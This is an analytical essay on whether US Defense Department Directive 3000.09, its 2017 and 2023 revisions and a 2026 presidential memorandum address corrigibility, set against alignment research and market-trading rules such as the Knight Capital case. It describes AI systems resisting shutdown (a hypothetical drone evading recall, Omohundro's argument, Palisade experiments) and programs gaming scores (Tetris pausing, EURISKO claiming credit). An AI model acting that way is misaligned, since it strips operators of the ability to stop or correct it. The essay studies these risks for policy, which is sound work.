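The directive gives people access to an off switch but mostly leaves out how the machine is disposed to respond when they use it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates the two. It assumes that safe shutdown procedures already exist, and describes a corrigible system as one that won't work against operators who try to use them. It also compares an incorrigible machine to an employee who ignores criticism. An employer can dismiss that employee, but having that power doesn't make the employee any better at listening.

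*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects to newspapers' description of earlier research on interruptions as "Google's big red button". It says that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the challenge is to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

Corrigibility and the directive's controls overlap, but neither guarantees the other. The invented planner could pass every test of the switch and still fly where the switch doesn't work, so the reply is right about more capable weapons. A drone could also be perfectly corrigible and still fall short of the directive, for instance by obeying a stop order that an enemy had forged.

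The directive's broad wording on loss of control would make the planner's behaviour a failure that officials must minimise. This wording is the best textual argument for equivalence, but it covers only the result. No clause requires designers to examine what the planner gains by staying out of contact, which they would have to do to prevent that result.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, make a similar criticism of a draft text from the UN talks on these weapons. They argue that its emphasis on human control neglects the possibility that a weapon might resist shutdown. Their hypothetical example is a unit that ignores a recall because it conflicts with orders to "defend at all costs." This is not the strongest example, since such an order practically tells the unit not to return. But the criticism also applies to the directive, whose deactivation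 clause assumes that only an equipment failure could prevent a system from shutting down on command.

That assumption was safe for a weapon running on fixed rules, but it would no longer be safe if a contractor replaced those rules with a learned planner, even with the same switch, manual and operator training.

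## Why weapons officials and alignment researchers used different words

When Carter signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, AI researchers weren't yet using the word "corrigibility", which Soares and colleagues introduced about two years later. The idea was already in print, but only in a few papers that weapons officials had little reason to read.

### What existed in November 2012

The main documents appeared in this order:

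- 2008: Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, publishes "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that a machine with almost any goal will resist attempts to switch it off unless its designers take precautions.
- 2010: Stuart Armstrong proposes utility indifference in a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- July 2012: The Defense Science Board reports on autonomy in the Pentagon's systems.
- November 2012: Carter signs the directive.
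- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes "Superintelligence", a book on the dangers of machines much cleverer than people.
- 2014–15: Soares and colleagues release the corrigibility paper.
- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which treats accidents in machine learning as a set of practical research questions.

The word's absence from the original directive therefore fits every explanation equally well. The absence of the idea may be more informative, depending on whether the drafters had come across it.

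Suppose a defender of the regulated-object explanation thinks that drafters who knew the idea would have put it into a rule on agents 80% of the time, while a sceptic puts the figure at 5%. If there was only a 5% chance that the drafters knew the idea, the chance that they would leave it out was:

Defender: 1 − 0.05 × 0.80 = 96%

Sceptic: 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75%

These figures are so close that the idea's absence barely favours the sceptic. If the drafters had been 90% likely to know the idea, the figures would be 28% and 95.5%, and its absence would favour the sceptic by more than three to one. Later texts are therefore a better test than the original.

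The 5% is a guess, and it may be too low, because a looser version of the idea was widespread. Anyone who had seen a Terminator film could have wondered whether a weapon might refuse to stop. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre finds the idea in Jewish legends of the golem, in *Frankenstein*, and in the 1920 Czech play that gave us the word "robot", in which synthetic humans rise up against their masters. He also quotes I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

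Omohundro argued that a machine could resist being turned off without being hostile or self-aware. His chess-playing robot resists because it can't win games once it is off. A drafter of the directive was much less likely to know this argument than the version about a hostile or self-aware machine, but Omohundro's was the one that would have been useful for writing a rule.

### Where the drafters found their terms

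The directive lists eight references, and all of them are the Pentagon's own policies.

| Policy | Date | What the directive uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Information assurance | 2002 | Safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms and security |
| Defense acquisition (two documents) | 2003 and 2008 | Ordinary approval of weapons, and legal reviews |
| Non-lethal weapons | 1996 | Electronic attack and similar force against equipment |
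| Technology security and foreign disclosure | 2012 | Sales and transfers to other countries |
| The directives programme | 2012 | When the directive itself expires |
| Law of war programme | 2006 | Legal reviews |
| Military training | 2009 | Training operators and units |

Four of the eight documents the directive cites are older than Omohundro's paper. A directive cites the policies it has to fit in with, so the list doesn't show what the drafters had read, and the directive doesn't name anyone they consulted. But the text did have to match those policies, and if the information-assurance policy already governs who may get into a system, it's natural to describe loss of control as something "unauthorized parties" cause.

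The testing rules come from ordinary software engineering. The Department of Defense says regression tests should check changes such as "enhancements, patches, emergency transports, or configuration changes", a list that would also suit a payroll system. The directive also requires commanders to follow "weapon system safety rules", which it does not explain because its readers already had them.

The directive mostly sorted existing weapons into categories. Scharre writes that the types it exempted from senior review were all in wide use. A policy organised this way takes most of its terms from the people who operate the weapons, and none of them had dealt with a machine that avoided being switched off.

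The drafters also faced a public argument about law. Human Rights Watch claimed that robots could never distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would do too much harm. Gubrud thought the directive was "calculated to preempt" this claim, and summed up its approach as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." The directive is unlikely to have been a direct reply, since Human Rights Watch published its report only two days before Carter signed. But the legal dispute was older than the report, and Scharre had been involved in the wider debate since 2008, so the directive's emphasis on human judgment makes sense as an answer to that dispute. The dispute was about whether a machine could lawfully fire, so nobody in it needed to ask whether the machine would accept correction.

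The Defense Science Board, by contrast, urged the Pentagon in a July 2012 report to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, noted in the week after the directive came out. The directive doesn't cite the board's report, so any influence can only be inferred. But the two documents are compatible, because a department that wanted more autonomy needed to persuade commanders that the weapons would work, and testing and training gave it a way to do so.

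Scharre also came to the subject through practical experience. He told TIME that a "light bulb" went on when he saw troops use a small robot to defuse a bomb. One of his early projects at the Pentagon was using robots to put more distance between soldiers and threats. Someone who first encounters robots this way will tend to think of them as useful equipment that may break.

The drafters had little technical reason to think otherwise. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, dates the start of the deep learning revolution to 2012, the year of the directive. Before that, engineers could usually identify the rule that had made a weapon fire, but when software learns its own rules from data, it is more natural to ask what else it has learned.

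### The same people, separate arguments

Some of the best-known people in the weapons debate were also worried about advanced AI in general. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the time Scharre wrote his book, more than 3,000 experts had backed a ban, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

The letter warned of a global arms race and of cheap weapons reaching terrorists and dictators. It called for meaningful human control but didn't discuss whether a weapon might resist that control. Hawking separately warned that advanced AI could redesign itself faster than people could keep up. The letter didn't include that argument, though the two warnings shared supporters.

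The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the clearest link between the fields. He spoke about autonomous weapons at the United Nations in April 2015, and a year later he co-wrote the off-switch game paper with Hadfield-Menell and others. Scharre's 2016 paper for CNAS cites Russell's UN talk, but only for the claim that computers now recognise objects about as well as people do. By 2018, Scharre was citing Russell on goals, quoting his comparison of a badly specified AI to the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". So contact between the fields didn't immediately spread the ideas that mattered for off switches.

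Scharre's 2016 paper refers directly to the alignment literature only once, in a footnote. Today's autonomous systems can't step outside their instructions when circumstances change. Scharre writes in the footnote that a future general AI might be able to, but warns that such a system would bring "potentially more serious challenges", and he refers readers to Bostrom's book. He therefore knew of this literature by February 2016 but evidently considered it a separate subject.

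He drew his main argument from the study of industrial accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal set off a chain of failures, a repair tag hid a warning light, and a pressure valve stuck open. According to CNAS, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

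The operators at Three Mile Island lost control of the plant because they didn't understand what it was doing, so better gauges would have helped. The operators of an incorrigible machine may understand perfectly well what it is doing and still be unable to stop it. For example, better gauges wouldn't bring back a drone that had learned to fly out of radio range.

The weapons field also had its own words for how a machine behaves without supervision. CNAS calls an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact "fail-safe" if it attacks only targets people have already approved, "fail-dangerous" if it may also use limited force to defend itself, and "fail-deadly" if it may attack new targets on its own. These terms describe what the vehicle does after the link fails. An alignment researcher would also ask whether the vehicle has a reason to make the link fail, as the drone in Hamilton's story did.

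Safety engineering also had the advantage of a record of success. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced a programme called SUBSAFE, which controls design, materials, construction and testing. As of 2003, it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. CNAS doubted that other parts of the military could copy this for autonomous weapons. But an official choosing between the two fields in 2016 would have found decades of results in safety engineering, while alignment research offered a paper that described its main problem as "wide-open".

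JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, said in a 2017 report for the Pentagon on AI that most computer scientists thought talk of AI as an existential threat was uninformed. That judgement concerns the most extreme outcome and leaves open whether a learned planner might avoid recall, which would be a serious fault in a weapon even if humanity were never in danger.

### What the lead drafter knew by 2018

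Scharre's *Army of None* is the best evidence of how much someone who had worked on the directive knew about alignment theory. In a chapter on advanced AI, he explains Omohundro's argument, reports an interview with Armstrong, and describes proposals for AIs that are "correctable by their human programmers or indifferent to whether they are turned off".

Scharre's passage fairly summarizes corrigibility and utility indifference without using either term. He may simply have wanted plain English for general readers. A search for the word "corrigible" would miss the passage, even though he plainly understood the idea.

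Scharre also argues that the problem isn't confined to machines as clever as people. In his view, an AI could be dangerous if it can do harm, has goals that don't match what people intend, and doesn't respond to correction. "General intelligence is not required," he writes. He backs this up with two very limited programs:

- A program that learned to play Tetris paused the game just before the final brick, so that it would never lose.
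- EURISKO, an AI from the early 1980s, was supposed to discover good rules for playing a game. One of its rules earned the top score of 999 by finding other successful rules and listing itself as their originator.

Both programs scored well in ways their makers hadn't intended, though neither resisted its operators. A similar program in a weapon might score well by ignoring a recall.

Scharre's account is weaker where he links correctable AI to "tool AI", the proposal to build advanced systems as tools for people to use rather than as independent agents. Soares and colleagues were working on a harder problem, how to make an agent that pursues a goal also accept correction. If designers could reliably build powerful AI that wasn't an agent, they would have much less need for corrigibility. Armstrong told Scharre that tool AIs "might not work", and that some could be as dangerous as general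 AIs.

In discussing how to keep military AI under control, Scharre worries mainly about an enemy hacking the weapons. He warns that one piece of malware could give the enemy control of a whole fleet, and recommends "human circuit breakers and hardware-level physical controls". Some hardware controls would also help against a weapon that interferes with its own off switch, because software can't rewrite a physical circuit. But Scharre presents them as protection from outsiders, much as the directive presents its anti-tamper mechanisms. His chapter on the directive describes the rules for testing and approval, but doesn't suggest adding one about resistance to shutdown.

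So Scharre knew about the ideas but didn't apply them to the directive, at least in these chapters. He left the Pentagon in 2013, according to TIME, before the corrigibility paper existed. His book doesn't show what the drafting group knew in 2012 or what his successors knew later, but by 2018 an official could have learned the basic argument from this popular book about autonomous weapons.

### The reasons officials gave

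Scharre also interviewed senior officials, and their answers are the closest thing to a documented explanation from the Pentagon. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, distinguished between narrow AI, which does a specific job, and general AI. He wasn't worried about narrow weapons, even ones that search an area and choose what to attack, because they "will only hit the targets that you program in". He thought the danger was a general AI that could rewrite its own code, but that this was "very, very, very far in the future". He said the Pentagon would be extremely careful about putting one in a weapon.

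Work's concern about self-rewriting code is the closest any of these officials comes to the theory of corrigibility, which holds that a machine should stay correctable even as it modifies itself. The directive requires new tests after people change a weapon's software, but it has no separate rule for a weapon that changes its own software, and Work did not expect to build one.

However, his distinction was too simple. The Tetris program was about as narrow as AI gets, and it still did something nobody had programmed it to do. A narrow program can also cause trouble without changing its own code if it learned a bad behavior in training.

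Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was one of the three officials whose approval the directive required. He told Scharre that no weapon had come close to needing the review, and that "the Terminator idea" was a long way off. Work also referred to the films, imagining that Skynet, their military AI, decides that "humans are the enemy now". Both men were probably right that no such machine was near. But Omohundro's argument was about a different kind of machine, one that isn't hostile to people and is only trying to finish its job. Officials who treated the worry as science fiction could dismiss the films' version without considering Omohundro's.

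Tousley, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worried most that autonomous systems were advancing faster than anyone's ability to test them. He wanted tests good enough to "quantify that we trust them". An alignment researcher could agree and still want to know whether those tests included a machine with an incentive to avoid its operator.

The two fields also used the word "agent" differently. According to Scharre, the Pentagon's official position is that machines are tools, not independent agents. He cites its Law of War Manual, which places legal duties on people and not on weapons. This is sensible as law because it keeps commanders from shifting blame for a war crime onto a missile. But a machine can plan without being legally responsible, and a drone that works out how to avoid recall is an agent in the sense that matters for corrigibility.

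The Pentagon considered a weapon a tool by definition, while the researchers behind tool AI thought designers would have to work to keep a system a tool and might fail. Selmer Bringsjord, who runs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, saw a "disconnect" between the Pentagon's position and a field whose long-term ambition was to build something like a person. Some people working for the Pentagon knew about that ambition. Micah Clark, a researcher then working for the Office of Naval Research, described it to Scharre in much the same terms but stressed that it wasn't the Navy's goal.

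The alignment researchers' reasons are more a matter of inference. They were most likely thinking about much more capable machines. A rule for Phalanx or Harpy would have done little to solve the problem in the corrigibility paper, since neither weapon could reason about its off switch. Weapons policy also involved a long-running legal and diplomatic dispute, which a small group of theorists might reasonably have left to others.

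Russell's work in both fields shows that the theory didn't rule out an interest in weapons. The 2015 letter also gave AI researchers a reason to get involved, which was to keep weapons from tarnishing their field and turning the public against it. That is a good reason to oppose a weapon, but it doesn't lead anyone to write a clause about how the weapon should respond to a stop order.

The two sides did agree that competition from less restricted systems could undo their plans. Armstrong doubted that tool AIs would last if unrestricted AIs turned out to be much more powerful. Work said the Pentagon might have to reconsider keeping people in charge of decisions if its enemies gained an advantage by letting machines make them.

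## Whether later revisions brought alignment terms in

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in May 2017 and again in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. The directive still lacked the word "corrigibility" in 2017, though the word had been in print for more than two years and was no longer too new to include.

The table shows how often each text uses six words that might signal contact with alignment research. The 2020 row covers the Pentagon's AI principles, which the department adopted separately and later copied into the directive.

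| Text | Corrigible | Alignment | Objective | Reward | Learning | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive with the 2017 change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five AI principles, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directive of 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Presidential memorandum, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last column leaves out the abbreviation "AI", which appears about 40 more times in the 2023 directive. "Objective" appears three times in all. The directive uses it once, for a military mission. The memorandum uses it once for what a chain of command is trying to accomplish and once, in a definition of "steerability", for what a machine pursues. "Agent" appears in the 2023 directive only in "DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons", a bureaucratic role.

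### An administrative change in 2017

Change 1, of 8 May 2017, altered almost nothing of substance. The Department of Defense describes it as an administrative update of organizational titles and references, and the text supports this. For example, a 2014 instruction called "Cybersecurity" replaced the 2002 policy on information assurance in the references, but the clauses that cite it still say "information assurance". Removing the clause on when the directive expires probably had the most practical effect.

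The 2017 text is therefore very weak evidence about why alignment terms are missing. Someone correcting titles has no occasion to add a rule about machines that resist shutdown, whatever they have read. Defenders and sceptics of the regulated-object explanation would both have expected to find no such terms.

### "Governable"

The first new language about stopping machines appeared outside the directive, in AI principles proposed in October 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board said the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The secretary of defense adopted a reworded version of the five principles in February 2020.

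In the Board's version of "governable", AI systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. It should also be possible to disengage or deactivate them, manually or automatically, if they show unintended escalation or other unintended behavior. The adopted version, which the Department of Defense reprinted in the 2023 directive, includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

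Dropping the word "escalatory" made little difference, because the Board's phrase "other behavior" already covered everything else. Dropping the mention of automatic deactivation could matter more. The Board's wording plainly allowed one program to monitor another and switch it off, which would be useful where a person has less than a second to react. The adopted version neither requires this nor rules it out.

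The wording also leaves unclear whether the Department of Defense or the AI must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. If the department must, the principle calls for a switch and people who can use it. If the AI must, it has to recognize its own misbehavior, which is much harder because a system that has misunderstood what its operators want may well misjudge whether it is misbehaving.

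On either reading, the "governable" principle goes further than the 2012 directive because it applies to all the department's AI, while the directive required a working override during an attack only for supervised weapons. The hypothetical drone that learned to fly behind a ridge, out of reach of a recall, would also fail the principle, since nobody intended that behavior and the operators can't deactivate the drone while it is there.

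Corrigibility is broader in one respect than the principle, which covers only systems that show unintended behavior. A corrigible machine stops whenever its operators tell it to, even when it is working perfectly and they have changed their minds, for instance because of a ceasefire.

The phrase "unintended engagements" has been in the directive since 2012, before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed unintended behavior, so the wording need not have come from alignment research.

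### What the 2023 reissue added

Garamone (2023), in the Pentagon news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed the 2023 reissue to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core of the directive as unchanged. Horowitz, who ran the office responsible, stressed clearer language in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), because he wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to share an understanding of what the directive says.

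Even so, the new text covers AI by name for the first time. The Department of Defense requires AI in weapons to follow the five principles, so "governable" now applies to every AI-enabled weapon the directive covers. Read literally, that principle seems to prohibit an AI-guided missile that nobody can recall. Yet Horowitz has cited a missile that nobody can overrule after launch as an example of a weapon that satisfies the human-judgment clause. The two can be reconciled if "deactivate deployed systems" means withdrawing a type of weapon from service, or if the missile's software doesn't count as AI. The second reading is fairly easy to argue because the directive doesn't define AI.

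The most interesting addition applies to weapons that need senior approval. Before the military fields one, tests must have shown that people can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that emerge later. A separate rule for every covered weapon with AI requires tests to show that people can rapidly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new data. Corrigibility includes accepting modification as well as shutdown, and no clause in the 2012 text came this close to covering modification.

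The purpose may have been mainly to keep up with the enemy, who might use a new decoy that the weapon has to learn to ignore. The rules also cover only what people can do to the weapon. That is adequate for a drone powered off in a hangar, because it can't resist a software update.

It is easier to test how fast a team can retrain a drone than whether retraining will fix its behavior. A team can show in advance that it can retrain the drone and reload its software in six hours, but not that this will remove a habit nobody has discovered yet. If the drone has learned to fly behind ridges and the new training data contains flat desert, the update will install correctly but the habit may survive.

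Another addition partly covers the case where a contractor replaces a weapon's fixed rules with a learned planner. An approved autonomous weapon now needs a new senior review if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the original approval. Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. Neither rule applies to weapons exempt from senior review, such as a supervised gun defending a crewed ship.

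The department also created a working group to advise the senior reviewers. It includes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and representatives of the policy, acquisition, research, testing and legal offices and the Joint Staff. The Pentagon's AI specialists are therefore regularly represented and could introduce ideas from alignment research. But every member must be a federal employee or on active duty, so outside researchers can't join.

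How much these additions changed in practice is uncertain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets from a 2021 memo, which had evolved from the ethical principles. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". (A search for alignment vocabulary would pick up that phrase, although it only means that the requirements and the policy don't match.)

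Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The division that helps teach these guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

### What the 2023 reissue removed

The 2023 text no longer contains the phrase "loss of control", which in 2012 could be read as including a weapon that evaded its operators. In its place, the Department of Defense refers eight times to interference by unauthorized parties.

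This was probably an editorial change, since Horowitz's office wanted clearer language. But it removed the ambiguity that had been the best textual support for the view that the directive already covered runaway weapons. That view now depends on the definition of failure, which still includes a system that can't perform "as intended or designed".

The revised directive also drops the rule that a semi-autonomous drone must not attack targets a human operator hasn't selected after it loses contact. That rule had incidentally removed a reason for a drone to cut its own communications link, because losing contact would not have allowed it to choose new targets.

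The 2023 version instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it isn't intended to work autonomously in any mode. A drone programmed to pick its own targets after losing contact would therefore need senior approval. The result may often be the same as before, but the new test depends on what the designers intend. A drone that had learned to treat lost contact as permission to pick targets would have no intended autonomous mode, and there is no longer a specific rule requiring its designers to prevent this behavior.

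Some of the changed definitions matter less here than they might seem to. For example, "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised", but the glossary still defines an operator as a person. A new sentence in the definition of failure is closer to alignment theory. Under it, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". Soares and colleagues had a similar concern when they required a corrigible agent to keep doing its normal task.

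None of these changes addresses what a weapon's objective might lead it to do. By 2023, this omission was harder to attribute to ignorance. In 2021, the Pentagon's safety engineers had listed "perverse instantiation" among the hazards of unmanned systems, so at least one idea from writing on AI risk had reached the department.

How much the omission counts against the regulated-object explanation depends on how often people who revise a rule add new ideas to it. If the 2023 drafters were 90% likely to know about corrigibility, the earlier figures favor the sceptic by more than three to one. But those figures have the defender expecting informed drafters to include the idea 80% of the time, which is high for people who meant to leave the core of the directive alone. If the defender's figure is 30% and the sceptic's is still 5%, the chances of leaving it out are:

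Defender: 1 − 0.90 × 0.30 = 73%

Sceptic: 1 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 95.5%

The omission then favors the sceptic by only 1.3 to one.

### Steerability and controllability

Language about a machine's objectives finally appeared in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June. It requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to make sure all AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

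In the memorandum, steerability means being able to "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives". The 2012 directive has nothing like this. Its state transition matrix also describes the weapon's internal behavior, but only which states the weapon can move between. Steerability is about what the system is trying to achieve and whether people can set that, which is a large part of what alignment researchers study.

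"Internal behavior" could mean the computations inside a model, which researchers can sometimes alter directly, or the model's general tendencies, which developers shape through training and instructions. The difference matters to a buyer because an agency that can use a model only through a company's servers can usually change its instructions but not its computations.

A steerable system can still be incorrigible. The engineers successfully steered the hypothetical drone toward destroying targets by rewarding it for each one, and it hides behind the ridge because it pursues that objective so well. The engineers could also try to steer it toward accepting recall, but Soares and colleagues left open the problem of writing an objective that does this reliably.

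The two properties are closer together in language models. In the Palisade experiments, even Grok 4 almost always accepted shutdown once researchers gave the instruction to allow it priority over all others. A model that is this easy to steer will mostly stop when told, provided that someone writes the instruction, which the memorandum doesn't require.

Controllability is closer to corrigibility. The White House defines it as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action ...". A system that hid its results or evaded correction would not meet this definition. But the definition adds little to the 2023 directive's rules on monitoring and reprogramming. Like those rules, it covers what people can do but not whether the machine would work against them.

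The memorandum also requires all AI that agencies adopt to be steerable and controllable, which may be more than anyone knows how to deliver. A later section directs the same agencies to prioritize research on technologies that would make AI steerable and controllable. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due in early October, 120 days after the memorandum. Until such methods exist, an official who certifies a system as steerable has no agreed way to check that it is.

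### Who may correct a system

Corrigibility theory usually treats a machine's programmers and operators as the same people, or at least as people who want the same thing. The memorandum separates them by directing agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, block its use, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval.

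The approval condition seems to apply only to changes. If so, a vendor couldn't keep a working off switch even with the government's permission. The memorandum protects the government's ability to correct the system but treats correction by its developers as a threat.

There are good reasons for this. A supplier with an off switch could veto a military operation, and an enemy could steal a remote switch. The 2012 directive also addressed the risk from unauthorized parties, though it was probably written with hackers in mind, not the manufacturer.

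The drawback is that the manufacturer may notice a fault first, because it can see how the same model behaves for thousands of other customers. If it discovers that an update has made the model sometimes fail to stop when ordered, it can disable the civilian copies immediately, but the military copies keep running until officials understand the warning and act on it. A contract could reduce the delay by requiring the company to report such faults at once, and the memorandum allows this.

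Part of the reason is political. According to Breaking Defense, the memorandum invited AI companies to work with the military if they complied with the Pentagon's demands, a condition obviously aimed at Anthropic. The memorandum also lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year, and Breaking Defense noted that this could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The memorandum also says the updated directive should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Given that background, the phrase is probably aimed at models that refuse military tasks because of their makers' rules. Taken literally, it asks for a disposition in the machine, which no version of the directive has done.

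Obedience of that kind differs from corrigibility. A model that declines to help select a target but shuts down as soon as an officer tells it to is corrigible, though the officer might not think it respects the chain of command. A model that finds reasons to delay a stop order is not corrigible, even if it has carried out every attack it was given.

### The overdue update

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security was still discussing what the update should contain. No updated text had appeared in public by 5 December.

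Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on related work in the department, including plans for a new headquarters to bring together the military's drone programs. The target dates she listed, from December 2026 to October 2027, cover career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not the directive.

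The Pentagon could have updated the directive without making the update public. It cleared both earlier versions for release, but it approved new guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 without disclosing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Congress should know about any update, because the secretary of defense has to notify it of any change.

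Officials' descriptions of the current directive are a poor guide to what the next version will contain. A Defense Department official said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 directive contains no such statement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention after activation.

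Senators reused the directive's old wording in their defense bill, which would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS noted that the bill doesn't explain the phrase. Horowitz told NOTUS he wasn't especially worried about an update, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He also said the 2023 directive was drafted to adapt to new technologies.

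The new directive must be consistent with the memorandum, so it will probably include the terms "steerable" and "controllable", at least by reference. Their inclusion alone would be weak evidence of what weapons officials had learned, since the president's order would be enough to explain it. A clause the memorandum doesn't require would be stronger evidence, such as one requiring a test of whether a weapon loses contact more often when a recall is more likely.

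### A new object or a new vocabulary

By 2026 the military was using a different kind of machine. The targeting guidance that NDTV described anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon's chief AI officer spoke of building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, although the department's official position had been that machines are tools. CSIS argues that the weapon is now partly the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike.

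So the timing loosely fits the regulated-object explanation, since officials started writing about a system's objectives once they had systems with something like objectives. But the memorandum's duties cover every AI technology that national security agencies adopt, which would include a program that sorts photographs or summarizes documents. The memorandum uses the language of objectives for AI in general and doesn't single out agents.

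The vocabulary had also been spreading, and two earlier documents help separate the effect of that spread from the effect of regulating AI. The 2023 directive covered AI by name but contained nothing about a machine's objectives, so adding AI wasn't enough to bring in alignment terms. The 2021 safety engineers' guide covered unmanned systems, much the same machines as the directive, yet it included "perverse instantiation", a term from writing on AI risk. This tentatively suggests that the vocabulary can enter a document without a change in what the document covers, if its writers have read about AI risk. However, a long guide for engineers also has more room for unfamiliar hazards than a short policy does.

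The memorandum's definitions point to a third route, through technical standards and existing law. Its wording for reliability and robustness closely follows a 2022 international standard that NIST, the US standards agency, used in its AI risk management framework. The phrase about objectives also has a precedent in the federal statute from which the memorandum takes its definition of AI. The statute describes a machine-based system that works toward "a given set of human-defined objectives". Someone drafting a definition of steerability could have started from that wording without reading any papers on alignment.

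"Controllable" may come from the dispute over vendors, since the paragraph that requires it then bars companies from disabling the government's AI. That dispute doesn't explain "steerable" as well. AI developers commonly use the word for how readily a model follows directions, and the memorandum was written to bring their most advanced models into government quickly. The word most likely came from the same companies as the models.

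## Other rules before 2020 that required a way to stop autonomous systems

The directive may have been the first national policy on fully autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch wrote, but other machines also acted faster than people could supervise them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted controls on automated trading two years before the directive. Later, the EU wrote rules for trading programs and California wrote them for cars with nobody inside. If one of these came closer than the directive to governing an agent, it would be a better test of the regulated-object explanation.

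### Five criteria

A rule is closer to one on controlling autonomous agents the more of these criteria it meets:

- Binding force: somebody has to obey the rule and can suffer for breaking it.
- A machine that chooses: the rule covers machines that pick consequential actions for themselves.
- A required means of stopping the machine.
- Approval before use.
- Retesting after changes.

The second criterion excludes most machinery law, which has long required emergency stop buttons on machines that aren't autonomous, such as presses and conveyor belts. The criteria don't include alignment vocabulary because the aim is to find the closest rules first and then check whether they use it.

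### The US market access rule and Knight Capital

A broker with "market access" can send orders straight to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires these brokers to limit the financial risks of that access. Their systems must reject any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, and any that looks like a mistake because of its price, its size or its duplication of another order. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these limits, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

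*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the same checks for a trader's mistyped order and a program's runaway orders. It doesn't mention algorithms or an off switch.

On 1 August 2012, 16 weeks before Carter signed the directive, the broker Knight Capital lost control of SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on.

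The old routine had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the routine, so the routine no longer stopped when an order was filled. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell, and it lost over $460 million.

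Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and named the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading, and at one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old routine there too.

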